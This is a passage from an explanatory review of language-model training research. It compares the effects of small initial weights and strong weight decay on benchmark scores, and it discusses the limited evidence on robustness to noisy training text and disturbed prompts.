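They also compared models with 2.4 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. The average advantage after fine-tuning was 3.4 points, and the GSM8K score rose from 52.8 to 63.8 per cent. Weight decay again increased tenfold, but q rose only from 0.5 to 0.58, which roughly halves the initial weights. At q = 1, this larger model had severe loss spikes, and its average score was 50.4, compared with 50.9 at q = 0.58.

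These comparisons change both settings, so they cannot show which one matters more. Hang and colleagues separated their effects in models with 180 million parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. The table gives the average score over eight tests.

| Exponent q | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| 0.3 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 35.8 |
| 0.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 0.8 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
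| 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 35.2 |

At the usual initialisation scale, raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the score by 3.3 points. Shrinking the initial weights by raising q from 0.5 to 1 added only 0.5 points at λ = 0.1, and slightly lowered the score at λ = 1. Decay therefore accounts for most of the gain in these models. With λ = 1, the weights also ended at a similar size regardless of their initial scale, much as decay erases the starting weights of the linear student.

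### Evidence on noise

None of these studies tests whether small initial weights or weight decay help a language model withstand randomly corrupted training text or disturbed prompts. The studies of repeated text measure validation loss and, in some cases, task scores, as do Han and colleagues and Hang and colleagues. Ali measures accuracy on new combinations. Web text contains errors, so a lower validation loss after repeated training may partly reflect greater tolerance of noise. Separating this effect from other improvements would require experiments with a controlled amount of noise.

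Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing label noise. They changed the answers for some pairs of symbols to break the arithmetic rule. Models with small initial weights needed more passes through the data to fit it as the number of exceptions grew, while models with ordinary initial weights needed about the same number regardless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slow learning could help identify faulty data. But the changed answers followed a fixed pattern, and the experiment measured how quickly the models fitted them, not whether the models still gave the correct answers.

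The nearest evidence on disturbed inputs comes from a different method, in which Xu and colleagues added a second training loss computed on copies of the text with randomly masked tokens. This lowered the validation loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. Both models had the same strong weight decay, so the improvement came from masking. The largest improvements often came where the preceding text contained rare names, mixed scripts or stray web markup, but the test text was not deliberately disturbed.
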